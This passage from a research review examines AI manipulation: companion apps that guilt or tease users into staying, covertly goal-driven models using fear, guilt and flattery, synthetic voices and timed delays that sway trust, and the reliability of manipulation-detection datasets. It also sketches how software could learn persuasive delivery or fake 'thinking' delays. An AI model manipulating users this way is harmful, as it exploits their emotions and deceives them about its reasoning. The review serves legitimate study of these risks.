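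Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters. Many make money from advertisements, subscriptions or extra features, so they benefit when people keep chatting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when someone tries to leave. In three sets of chatbot data, between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations included a goodbye, and the proportion was higher in long conversations.

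The researchers tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now." Two people checked 200 replies from each app for manipulation. They found it in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation.

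To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
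| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that it hasn't had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other replies made some people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of participants who sent another message, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

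The hint, the most effective reply, was also one of the least resented. When another 1,137 people read these exchanges, the plea and the grabbed arm made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. The hint did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have little reason to remove the hint.

This is good evidence that people encounter manipulative messages in products they already use, but not that models produce them unprompted. The audit shows what a companion wrote, but not its instructions or training. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some may have been possessive because someone had written them that way. Some of the coding is also disputable. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without being manipulative, whereas hinting at one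 more thing to say is clearly manipulative if there is nothing to say. Still, Flourish's figure of zero suggests that a company can avoid the problem if it wants to.

### A hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate

Some laboratory tests come closer to showing what a model does without being told to manipulate. In the Google DeepMind experiments from the first section, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal. They found manipulative cues in 30.3 per cent of its replies about public policy when they also told it to use such cues, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it only the goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear or guilt and attacks on other people or groups.

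A model given something to sell sometimes uses these devices without being told to. Most chatbot conversations don't begin with a covert goal, so the 8.8 per cent figure isn't a rate for ordinary use. It is also an imperfect measure of manipulation, because another language model counted the cues and honest speakers use some of them too.

Telling the model to manipulate had little effect on whether it succeeded. The instruction changed more minds about health supplements and strengthened more people's existing preferences about investments, but it made no significant difference on any measure in the policy conversations. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while attacks on others were associated with more change in beliefs. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to fear when a participant was already resisting. Both these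 experiments and the work of Sabour and colleagues suggest that instructions about technique may add little once a chatbot has a hidden goal.

Developers disagree about how to handle this risk. In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities its safety framework tracks. The same year, OpenAI removed persuasion from its equivalent list and said it would deal with the risk through rules on how its models behave and how people may use them.

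*CogManip* compares 13 models in 1,000 invented scenarios, such as giving consumer advice or emotional support. GPT-4o plays the user for four turns and then, in a separate role, scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it was about as capable, which suggests that more capable models don't have to be more manipulative. The most common strategies included excessive flattery and pretending to be neutral. No model flatly denied something that the user knew to be true.

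These scores are even less informative about ordinary use than Google DeepMind's. The researchers gave each model a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses. They told the simulated user to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time when the model exploited a weakness. The judge could read the model's private reasoning and was told to count even one unnecessary sympathetic sentence if the model had planned it. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human annotators' scores (0.46). The benchmark may still be useful for comparing models or testing the effect of different instructions. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, its score fell by 1.4 points for encouraging dependence and by 1.0 for emotional blackmail.

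### Does it work outside experiments?

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can persuade people. He cites *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), in which chatbots did better than experienced campaigners at getting people to part with money. But he objects that most of the evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to use a chatbot. In ordinary life, he argues, it is hard to get people's attention and harder to change their views.

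This objection has most force for political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot. Their participants continued for seven turns on average when they could have stopped after two, but they had signed up for a study. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect still remained a month later. Simon also mentions an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 using AI, including the expense of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful for a campaign but not transformative.

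Simon's contrast between manipulation and reasons that people can inspect also matters for the political experiments. It would be a mistake to call the whole 10-point shift either manipulation or rational persuasion. Much of what changed people's minds was accurate information, but a substantial share of the claims were false, and few participants could have checked them during the conversation.

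The distinction is less reassuring about the other experiments. Sabour and colleagues' chatbots concealed their purpose, as did the unlabelled advertisements. A companion that pleads with someone not to leave is hardly offering reasons. It is still unclear how large these effects would be if people were spending their own money or dealing with their own troubles.

Getting people's attention is also less of an obstacle when they come to the chatbot themselves, as they do when they open a companion app or ask which boiler plan to buy. The audit of companion apps didn't depend on paid volunteers, although the experiments on how long people stayed did. Even in those experiments, the most effective message kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. Nobody knows whether the effect becomes serious for someone who says goodbye to a companion every night.

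In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't signed up for a study. They secretly posted AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Some of the comments came from invented characters, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. According to a draft of the study, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones did. After the forum's users protested, the researchers decided not to publish. The experiment didn't have to win people's attention, because they had already asked for arguments, and readers couldn't examine the false life stories the way they could examine reasons.

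## Can AI systems learn to use silence, timing and tone of voice?

Most of the chatbots in those experiments replied in text. A chatbot that speaks also needs a pitch, pace and loudness for every phrase, and even a text chatbot can pause before answering. Developers can already control these things in detail. It is less clear whether a machine's delivery changes what people believe or buy, or whether a machine would learn a persuasive delivery if its training rewarded persuasion.

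### How software controls its delivery

The simplest way to give an AI system a particular tone of voice is to describe that tone in its instructions. In a 28-day trial that 981 people completed, some participants used a version of ChatGPT's voice mode with instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. Others used a version with instructions to be formal and keep a neutral tone whatever the user felt. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reprints these instructions, which are only two or three sentences long, so changing a product's manner takes little effort. The trial, which *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) also describes, was about users' well-being, not persuasion.

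A description like that leaves the details of pitch and loudness hidden inside the model. *BATONVOICE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes them explicit by splitting the job between two models. A language model reads the text and an instruction, such as "sound worried", and plans the delivery in numbers. A text-to-speech model then turns the text and plan into sound.

The plan divides the text into segments that last about a second or more. For each segment it gives the average pitch, how steeply the pitch rises or falls, the loudness and its direction of change, and how bright the voice sounds. The language model also receives the speaker's normal values, such as an average pitch of 226 hertz. A simplified, invented plan for the boiler seller's line about January might look like this:

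| Segment | Average pitch | Pitch movement | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Picture them in January" | 215 hertz | Slight fall | Just below normal |
| "with no heating" | 195 hertz | Steep fall | Well below normal |

The planner doesn't use separate numbers to set pace and pauses. More words in a segment imply faster speech, and the boundary between two segments marks a possible pause. The planner could therefore mark a possible pause before "with no heating", but it couldn't set its length to exactly one second.

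The text-to-speech model was trained on more than 500 hours of speech in which these features had been measured, so nobody had to label recordings as angry or warm. A better language model improves the delivery without any change to the synthesiser. When a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote the plans, 29.8 per cent of test sentences conveyed the intended emotion, compared with 57.6 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them. The higher figure probably overstates the system's ability, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged which emotion each recording conveyed, and the planning instructions asked for wildly exaggerated values. Human annotators preferred BatonVoice to a commercial system, Minimax-2.5-HD, only 30 per cent of the time.

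Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a system that also adapts its delivery to the person it is talking to. It works in four steps:

1. One component transcribes the user's speech, labels its emotion, and measures its speed, loudness, pauses and fillers such as "um".
2. A language model turns the measurements into a description in words, such as "quiet and hesitant".
3. A second language model writes a reply and picks an emotion for it, with an intensity from 0 to 1.
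4. A synthesiser speaks the reply, with settings that depend on the chosen emotion and on how the user sounded.

One of the measurements is a score for how certain the user sounds:

certainty = 0.55r + 0.25(1 − p) + 0.20(1 − f)

Here r is the user's speaking rate, rescaled so that two words per second counts as 0 and six as 1; p is the share of time the user is silent; and f is the filler rate, scaled to reach 1 when a fifth of the words are fillers. Suppose a parent speaks at three words per second, is silent 40 per cent of the time and uses fillers for 5 per cent of her words. Her score is 0.55 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.75 ≈ 0.44. Someone who speaks at five words per second, is silent 10 per cent of the time and uses no fillers scores 0.84. PRISM uses a gentler voice with users who score low. If the user pauses a lot, it adds short pauses after punctuation to sound patient.

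The researchers built PRISM to comfort people and chose the weights in the formula by hand. More than half of the score depends on speed, so anyone who naturally speaks slowly will seem unsure. A sales system could still use a score like this to find hesitant customers and then reassure or hurry them. This is an inference, since nobody tested PRISM on sales.

### Selling with a synthetic voice

In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic voices on shoppers. They created five versions of a female Mandarin voice with a commercial speech synthesiser.

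| Voice | Pace | Pitch | Pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Slow | Low | Few and well timed |
| Friendly | Moderate | Higher | Relaxed and natural |
| Emotional | Moderate | Variable | Placed for effect |
| Urgent | Fast | Slightly high | Short |
| Uncertain | Slow | Medium | Frequent |

Each voice came in a normal and an exaggerated version, and the researchers compared both with a neutral voice like an ordinary voice assistant's. The 36 participants used a mock shopping site and a question-answering site where the researchers tried to get them to accept false claims. Depending on the task, the voice promoted one option over others, encouraged people to buy a product or believe a claim, or played something down, such as a reason to return a purchase.

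The authoritative voice had the most striking effect. In the shopping task, 2.9 per cent of choices went to the promoted product when the voice was neutral, 35.3 per cent when it was authoritative and 61.7 per cent when it was exaggeratedly authoritative. In the question-answering task, the authoritative voice raised choices of the false option from 22.7 to 77.3 per cent, and exaggerating it made no further difference. The emotional voice had about the same effect in that task, raising choices of the false option from 27.2 to 81.8 per cent.

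The other tasks produced smaller and more mixed results. On a seven-point scale, the emotional voice raised people's willingness to buy from 3.12 to 3.76. But the urgent voice reduced trust in a false claim from 4.78 to 3.85, and the friendly voice reduced it from 4.91 to 4.42. One participant found the friendly voice too casual for the subject and began to doubt the information. Another said urgency in the shopping task was motivating at first but provoked resistance when it became too strong.

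Zhang and colleagues describe the biggest shopping result as an increase of 2,027.6 per cent. The figure is so large mainly because almost nobody chose the product when the voice was neutral. The reported percentages fit 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. If one more person had chosen the product with the neutral voice, the increase would have been 950 per cent. The gain in percentage points is a better measure because it would have fallen only from 59 to 56.

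Even that gain is hard to believe as an estimate of a voice's effect. In Van Zant and Berger's last experiment, using a persuasive human voice convinced only about one extra listener in twenty. The participants in the study that found the gain were friends and acquaintances who recruited one another, with an average age of 22.6, and they clicked on what they would buy instead of spending their own money. If only the promoted option had an unusual voice, some may also have chosen it just because it stood out.

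The results for the neutral voice are another reason for caution. Willingness to buy after hearing it ranged from 2.88 to 3.50, depending on which other voice it was compared with. The neutral voice was the same each time, so this 0.62-point difference must come from the products, the people or chance. It is almost as large as the 0.64-point gain from the emotional voice.

The experiment also can't show what pauses contribute, because they never varied on their own. The exaggerated authoritative voice was about two semitones lower than the neutral voice, slower and different in quality, and it was silent for 33 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the neutral voice. Any of these differences could have caused the effect. Not every voice matched its description, either. The normal friendly voice was supposed to be higher than usual, but it averaged 225 hertz, while the neutral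 voice averaged 248.

Recognising a tone offered little protection, which may be the most useful finding. Participants identified the voices correctly 76 per cent of the time when the researchers asked them afterwards. This agrees with the human experiments, in which a persuasive voice worked even on listeners who could tell that the speaker wanted to persuade them.

### A chatbot that times its silences

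A text chatbot can use silence by varying how long it waits before replying. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, built one that adjusts its wait to what the user has just written. They first identified 289 examples of a listener using silence or replying promptly in ten videos of counselling sessions, and sorted them into five strategies.

| Strategy | When the listener uses it | Length of silence |
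|---|---|---|
| Reflective silence | The speaker wants their feelings acknowledged | 1–2 seconds, partway through the reply |
| Facilitative silence | The speaker is vague or trails off | 2–3 seconds |
| Empathic silence | The speaker is deep in an emotion or a fixed belief | 2–15 seconds |
| Holding space | The speaker is in intense distress | 3–16 seconds |
| Immediate response | The speaker wants information | None |

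The chatbot runs on GPT-4o, which first sorts each user message into one of eight subcategories of the five strategies. "People like me just don't succeed", for example, calls for a form of empathic silence. The software then sets a delay and prompts the model for a particular kind of reply. While the user waits, a status bar shows a message such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly". Two researchers later labelled 426 of the chatbot's turns, and its choice of strategy matched theirs 86 per cent of the time.

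Fifty people, most of them students, discussed a career problem and a relationship problem from invented stories. Half used a chatbot with timed silences, and half used one that answered as fast as it could. The chatbot with silences seemed more human and easier to talk to in both conversations. Its users also engaged more and disclosed more about themselves.

The effect on trust was narrower. Jiang and colleagues distinguished affective trust, the feeling that the chatbot cares, from cognitive trust, the belief that it is competent. Timed silences raised affective trust from 4.73 to 5.45 on a seven-point scale in the career conversation (p = 0.024). They had no significant effect on affective trust in the relationship conversation, or on cognitive trust in either conversation. The researchers suggest that people with a career problem want practical advice, so they value signs that the chatbot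 has thought about their problem.

Silence may not fully explain the results. The two chatbots also had different status messages and instructions about what to say, and only one had detailed guidance from counselling sessions. The researchers used software to compare the meaning of the two sets of replies and found no overall difference, but such a check could miss a few well-chosen sympathetic phrases. One of the three questions about affective trust was whether the chatbot's "response pace" made it seem caring, which invited people to credit the pace. Two of the measures of self-disclosure were total counts of emotional words and of pronouns such as "I" and "my". These totals rise when people chat for longer, even if they reveal nothing more personal in each message.

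Jiang and colleagues wanted to make chatbots better listeners, and they didn't test whether timed silences could lead anyone into a bad decision. Someone could plausibly use the same method to manipulate people, though this is an inference. A companion app that makes money from long conversations would benefit if users opened up, and a fraudster would benefit from knowing what people fear.

The method also raises a question about honesty. One participant asked whether it was all right to check a partner's phone, and found the chatbot's disapproval more convincing because it took longer to reply. The participant took the delay as a sign of careful thought, as it might be in a friend. But the software set the length of the delay for its effect on the user, and the model did not need the extra time to write its answer. On Noggle's trickery account, a designer who adds a delay to make the chatbot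 seem to think harder than it does is encouraging a false belief, even if the advice is good.

### Do people trust slow answers?

Evidence is mixed on whether people trust an algorithm more when it responds slowly. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Park and others in which people trusted an algorithm's accurate advice more, and followed it more often, when it arrived slowly. But Emir Efendić, Philippe van de Calseyde and Anthony Evans (2020) found the opposite in seven studies with 1,928 participants. People relied less on an algorithm's prediction when it took longer, although they judged a person's prediction more favorably when it was slow.

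Efendić and colleagues argue that people take a delay as a sign of effort from both humans and computers, but expect predictions to be hard for humans and easy for computers. A slow computer therefore seems to be struggling with an easy task, and people have less confidence in it. If they are right, a delay should help a chatbot most when the question seems hard even for a machine. It would probably help more when a user asks whether to check a partner's phone than when they ask the price of a boiler repair.

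What people see while they wait also matters. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton (2011) found that people valued a travel website more when it displayed the work it was doing during a delay, and sometimes preferred it to a site that gave the same results instantly. The boiler company's chatbot could exploit this by displaying "Comparing 40 repair plans…" for eight seconds without comparing anything, then recommending the company's plan. Many chatbots now spend extra time on hard problems, and users who have learned that a wait can mean a better answer may be easier to fool with a fake delay.

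### Speech against text

*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) reports that earlier studies had mixed results on whether spoken chatbots persuade people more than typed ones, and suggests that the quality of the synthetic voice may explain why. In its experiment, 212 people interacted with a software agent that recommended a camera. The agent either typed, spoke in a standard synthetic voice, or spoke with prosody that suited what the listener already knew. Speakers normally stress new information. For example, a seller would stress "ninety pounds" when asked what the boiler plan costs, but "repairs" when asked what the £90 buys.

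People who heard the voice with suitable prosody had a better opinion of the brand than those who read text, apparently because the agent seemed more human and its advice more personal. This is some evidence that a well-delivered voice can be more persuasive than text. But the reported advantage is over text, not the standard voice, so it is hard to say how much the prosody contributed. Liking a camera brand is also very different from being persuaded to make a harmful purchase.

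A much larger experiment shows that spoken AI conversations can change political opinions. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views instead. The model either had instructions to maintain one of the two positions or had no assigned position, but it was not told to persuade.

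| Position given to the model | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |
| None | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |

The researchers looked for an explanation of these differences in the model's words. They used another language model to analyse the transcripts and found that GPT-4o introduced new evidence in 98 per cent of the conversations in which it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. When it argued the other side, it hedged more, changed the subject more often, and usually did not address the reasons of people who disagreed. GPT-4o was flattering or accommodating in almost all the conversations, but this had no detectable link with changes of opinion.

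These results don't show what the voice added, because the researchers didn't vary the delivery or include a typed version. They say there is little evidence comparing spoken and typed persuasion. Their results also give a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people how they felt. Participants rated the model about equally persuasive whichever position it took, but it shifted opinions much more in one direction than the other.

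A spoken chatbot can also be less persuasive than a human speaker. In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could shift political opinions, with more than 3,800 participants, and reported that its conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with a person. Newer voices sound more natural, so the comparison may no longer hold.

Speech and text are hard to compare fairly because people say different things when they talk. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Modi Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones, but they covered a wider range of ideas. If a spoken chatbot changed more minds, the reason might be this wider range of ideas rather than a persuasive voice. To separate the two, researchers would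 have to give everyone the same words and vary only whether people read them, heard them in a flat voice or heard them in a persuasive one.

### Learning delivery from results

The software in these studies followed instructions about delivery but did not discover what persuades people. Zhang and colleagues designed their five voices from earlier psychological research, and Jiang and colleagues copied their silences from counsellors. PRISM adjusts its voice using rules its developers wrote. BatonVoice's final round of training rewarded speech that was intelligible and not too slow, regardless of its effect on listeners.

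The kind of training described in the previous section could, in principle, also reward how a reply is spoken. Hackenburg and colleagues used a scoring model to choose among replies. A speech system could produce 12 recordings of one reply, with different pauses and pitches, and play the one that a similar model rated most likely to make a sale. The scoring model would need data on how listeners had responded to earlier recordings, which a company that sells by telephone could collect.

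Each change in delivery would probably have a small effect, but software can learn from small effects if it makes enough calls. Suppose the boiler company sells its plan on 10 per cent of automated calls, and that a pause before "with no heating" would raise this to 11 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of calls it needs with each version is

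n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.01² ≈ 14,700.

A human seller making 20 calls a day would need about four years to make both sets of calls, while software making 10,000 a day would need three days. Nobody at the company would have to know why the pause worked, or even that the software was using it, and the transcripts of the two sets could be identical.

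## What do the text datasets contain, and do their annotators agree?

Researchers use datasets of text labelled by people to train and test software that detects manipulation. Some of these datasets contain speeches, news and online posts, and others contain conversations. A detector's score depends on the labels, so it matters who the annotators were, what they read and how often they agreed.

### Making a dataset

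For *A dataset for detecting emotional manipulation techniques in Lithuanian text*, Butkienė, Šukys and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 readers' comments, most of them from the news site Delfi. They searched an archive of comments on articles from 2010 to 2014 for words connected with targets of hate speech, such as nationality and sexual orientation, and kept the comments that looked manipulative. They added 105 comments from Facebook discussions between 2021 and 2025. Because they went looking for manipulation, the dataset can't show how common it is among Lithuanian commenters.

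The guidelines define 14 techniques. Four researchers took a two-week course on them and practised on a test batch. Whenever an unclear case led them to change a rule, they rechecked the comments they had already labelled. One such case was a proverb about a pig that gets into a church and climbs onto the altar. It means roughly "give them an inch and they'll take a mile", so the team decided that such proverbs didn't usually count as name calling, even if they compared someone to an animal.

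The annotators also had rules for where a span begins and ends. They included the target of an insult where they could. They kept question marks and exclamation marks, which add force, but usually left out a final full stop. Spans could overlap, so a long appeal to fear might contain a piece of name calling. Overlap helps explain how comments that average only 238 characters can also average 5.3 spans.

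All four researchers labelled every comment independently, then compared their answers in pairs and met as a group to agree on the final labels. They also tried to label the emotion each comment was meant to arouse, but gave up because their answers varied too much. For example, a claim that migrants are thieves and terrorists could arouse fear, distrust or anger.

### Speeches, news and posts

Most datasets of public text follow the collection of English news articles that Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues labelled in 2019. A 2020 competition also used news articles. In 2021, researchers labelled 950 memes from public Facebook groups for 22 persuasion techniques, two of which occur only in images. A 2023 competition covered news in nine languages, and one in 2024 used more than 10,000 memes.

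For their 2025 competition, Piskorski and colleagues collected 283 documents. The Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish and Slovene ones came from parliamentary debates, and the Russian ones mostly from social media. Two people labelled each document, and a curator checked their labels against the guidelines and merged them. Competitors had to label whole paragraphs. In the test material, the share of paragraphs with at least one persuasion technique ranged from 32 per cent in Slovene to 75 per cent in Russian. The difference probably has more to do with subject than with nationality, because many of the Russian texts were about the war in Ukraine, while the Slovene politicians were discussing topics such as forestry and an airport.

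The corpus that Piskorski and colleagues published in 2026 contains 7,412 spans in 222 documents. The documents are the Bulgarian, Polish and Russian ones from the competition, so the two datasets are not independent. The corpus adds labels for single sentences and exact spans. Loaded language is the most common technique, with 1,110 examples, and false equivalence is the rarest, with 74. Annotators had most trouble with techniques that depend on context. To recognise a straw man, for instance, they had to remember what the opponent had said.

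ProBel, from Kmainasi and colleagues, is much larger, with about 48,000 items. The Arabic part combines news paragraphs with posts about the Israeli–Palestinian war, and the English part comes from 347 news articles. At least two people labelled each text, and experts then decided the final labels. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote an explanation of each final label, so the explanations show how someone could justify a label rather than why the annotators chose it.

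### Conversations

Examples of private manipulation are harder to collect, since few people would share recordings of their arguments, so Wang and colleagues used film scripts for MentalManip. They picked out likely dialogues from about 220,000 exchanges by searching for 175 phrases that often occur in manipulative talk, and by training a classifier on dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged. They checked 1,378 of the flagged dialogues by hand and judged only 464 manipulative. Seventeen students then labelled the candidates, three to each dialogue, and 4,000 dialogues passed a quality review. About 70 per cent of these are manipulative, a proportion that mostly reflects the filtering.

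For more natural speech, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built ReaMent, a dataset of 5,000 short dialogues from web videos, in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation*. The paper describes the talk as unscripted. Software transcribed it, and in one published example a single turn seems to contain both speakers' words. Twelve students gave yes-or-no labels. To qualify, each had to match MentalManip's labels on at least 85 of 100 film dialogues.

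Both datasets treat a conversation as an exchange between two people. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) studies groups instead. Its dataset, MultiManip, contains 220 dialogues from transcripts of *Survivor*, a reality show in which contestants vote one another out. Five students labelled each dialogue, and the majority decided the final label.

*CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the courtroom dataset, LegalCon, which has 1,063 conversations, most of them around 1,000 words long. It also identifies the main manipulator in each manipulative conversation. Many of the transcripts are from the US Supreme Court, but others are from television programmes such as *The People's Court*, which the researchers acknowledge are staged. The four researchers labelled the conversations themselves, with some help from language models, and tried to keep only those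 on which most of them agreed.

*CultureManip* (2025) describes a small dataset for comparing languages, with 100 conversations from film subtitles in each of English, Spanish, Chinese and Tagalog. Two native speakers of each language decided which conversations were manipulative and chose techniques from MentalManip's list.

### Labelling honest persuasion too

SafePersuasion, from Kong and colleagues, includes rational persuasion techniques as well as manipulative ones. Its 1,887 comments come from the Reddit forum Change My View. The researchers kept comments of 70 to 200 characters, removed abusive ones, and used two language models to pick out likely examples of both kinds. Two of the researchers then labeled each comment as rational persuasion or manipulation and identified the technique it used. They labeled 1,165 comments as rational and 722 as manipulative.

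The choice of technique also determines whether a comment counts as manipulative, because the scheme classes six of its ten techniques as manipulative in advance and the other four, such as logical appeal and personal disclosure, as rational. An annotator who thought a comment used social conformity honestly could not record that. This restriction applies to every comment except the 160 labelled "others", which fitted none of the listed techniques.

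Some of the published examples are labelled as manipulation but may not be. One commenter reports that most young women in Germany shave and that those who don't are often ridiculed. The annotators labelled this social conformity, which counts as manipulation, but the writer may simply be describing what they have seen. Another commenter says that released prisoners have no job or home and are more likely to harm themselves or society. The annotators labelled this othering, which means setting "us" against "them", but the writer could just as well have been arguing for more help for prisoners. The comment alone doesn't show which was intended, and the annotators labelled it without the rest of the discussion.

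### What the agreement figures mean

| Dataset and source | Language | Size | Unit labelled | Number of labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavic competition (debates, posts) | Five Slavic languages | 283 documents | Paragraph | 25 techniques | Not given |
| Slavic corpus (debates, posts) | Bulgarian, Polish, Russian | 222 documents, 7,412 spans | Span, sentence | 25 techniques | Not given |
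| Lithuanian dataset (readers' comments) | Lithuanian | 1,000 comments, 5,300 spans | Span | 14 techniques | Alpha 0.59 |
| ProBel (news, posts) | Arabic, English | About 48,000 items | Item, span | 23 techniques | Gamma 0.546 (Arabic), 0.535 (English) |
| MentalManip (films) | English | 4,000 dialogues | Dialogue | Yes/no, 11 techniques, 5 weaknesses | Kappa 0.596 (yes/no) |
| ReaMent (web videos) | English | 5,000 dialogues | Dialogue | Yes/no | Kappa 0.52 |
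| MultiManip (reality television) | English | 220 dialogues | Dialogue | Yes/no, 11 techniques | Kappa 0.429 |
| LegalCon (real and staged courts) | English | 1,063 conversations | Conversation | Yes/no, main manipulator, 11 techniques | Kappa 0.68 (yes/no), 0.59 (manipulator); alpha 0.41 (techniques) |
| CultureManip (film subtitles) | English, Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog | 400 conversations | Conversation | Yes/no, 11 techniques | 37–76% (not corrected for chance) |
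| SafePersuasion (Reddit) | English | 1,887 comments | Comment | Rational or manipulative, 10 techniques | Kappa 0.69–0.71 (rational or manipulative) |

Researchers usually call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate". MentalManip's published counts make it possible to see what that means in practice. All three annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, or 73 per cent. In the other 27 per cent, two agreed and one didn't, so only one of the three possible pairs matched. The average agreement between two annotators was therefore 0.73 + 0.27/3 = 0.82. They answered "yes" about 66 per cent of the time, which gives a chance agreement of 0.66² + 0.34² ≈ 0.55, and

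kappa = (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.60.

So any two annotators gave different answers for nearly one dialogue in five. For ReaMent the same calculation gives 22 per cent.

Annotators agreed less on how someone was being manipulated than on whether it was happening. Wang and colleagues kept a technique label only if at least two of the three annotators had chosen it. About a quarter of the manipulative dialogues had no technique label as a result, and about three-quarters had no label for the targeted weakness. In LegalCon, agreement was also lower on the techniques (0.41) than on whether a conversation was manipulative (0.68), although the two figures are different statistics.

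Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic used for the Lithuanian comments, corrects for chance much as kappa does. The version for spans gives partial credit for overlap, such as when one person marks "zealots" in the driving-charge leaflet and another marks "anti-car zealots". Alpha is 0.59 overall, but it ranges from 0.69 for expressions of support down to 0.23 for comparisons with Hitler or Stalin. The final dataset has only 55 of these comparisons, so a few missed spans could lower their figure a lot.

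ProBel's gamma also accounts for both the position and the label of a span. But Kmainasi and colleagues compared each annotator with the final version, which experts had produced by reviewing the annotators' work. Two annotators would probably agree less with each other than with a version that each had contributed to.

The figures for SafePersuasion are the highest in the table, but they come from the last two of six practice rounds. After each round of 50 comments, the two annotators spent one to three hours discussing their differences. When the practice rounds were over, they divided the remaining 1,700 comments, so only one person labelled each. The high kappa shows that two people can learn to apply the scheme the same way. A third person who had only read the guidelines might agree with them much less.

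### Differences between cultures

In CultureManip, the two annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer for 76 per cent of the Spanish conversations, 62 per cent of the English, 50 per cent of the Chinese and 37 per cent of the Tagalog. In a conference abstract about the dataset, Xiong calls the task "culturally dependent". The full paper suggests that Chinese and Filipino speakers avoid open confrontation, which makes manipulation harder to see in a transcript. But it also describes Spanish-speaking cultures as indirect, and the Spanish annotators agreed most often.

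The annotators' comments suggest simpler explanations. Both Spanish annotators found their conversations easy to judge because they contained so many insults or other harsh language. One Tagalog annotator complained about the poor translation, and the other thought this colleague was picking out lines that weren't really manipulative. Their agreement of 37 per cent is below the 50 per cent expected from two people tossing coins, which suggests that they had very different ideas of what counted as manipulative. With only two annotators per language, it is impossible to distinguish cultural differences from individual ones.

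ProBel also differs by language, with at least one technique appearing in 63.7 per cent of the Arabic items but only 28.0 per cent of the English ones. Many of the Arabic items are whole paragraphs, which have more room for a technique than a sentence does, and the Arabic posts all concern a war, so the gap doesn't mean that Arabic writers use more propaganda.

A better example of culture affecting a label comes from Lithuania. One commenter wrote that a politician called Tomaszewski "works for Moscow", not for his constituents. The team wasn't sure whether this was an accusation or an attempt to frighten readers. They chose "appeal to fear" because of Lithuania's geopolitical situation, but acknowledged that there were arguments for the other label. Annotators in a country with less to fear from Russia might have seen only an accusation. To measure such effects properly, researchers would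 need people in several countries to label good translations of the same texts.

### Is disagreement a mistake?

Some researchers treat disagreement mainly as error to be reduced by better training and supervision. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) studied people labelling memes with 22 techniques while an expert continually reviewed their work. They sorted the mistakes into types and found that the expert's feedback corrected some types better than others. They concluded that agreement alone is not enough to show that labels are correct, and they recommend expert oversight and regular checks.

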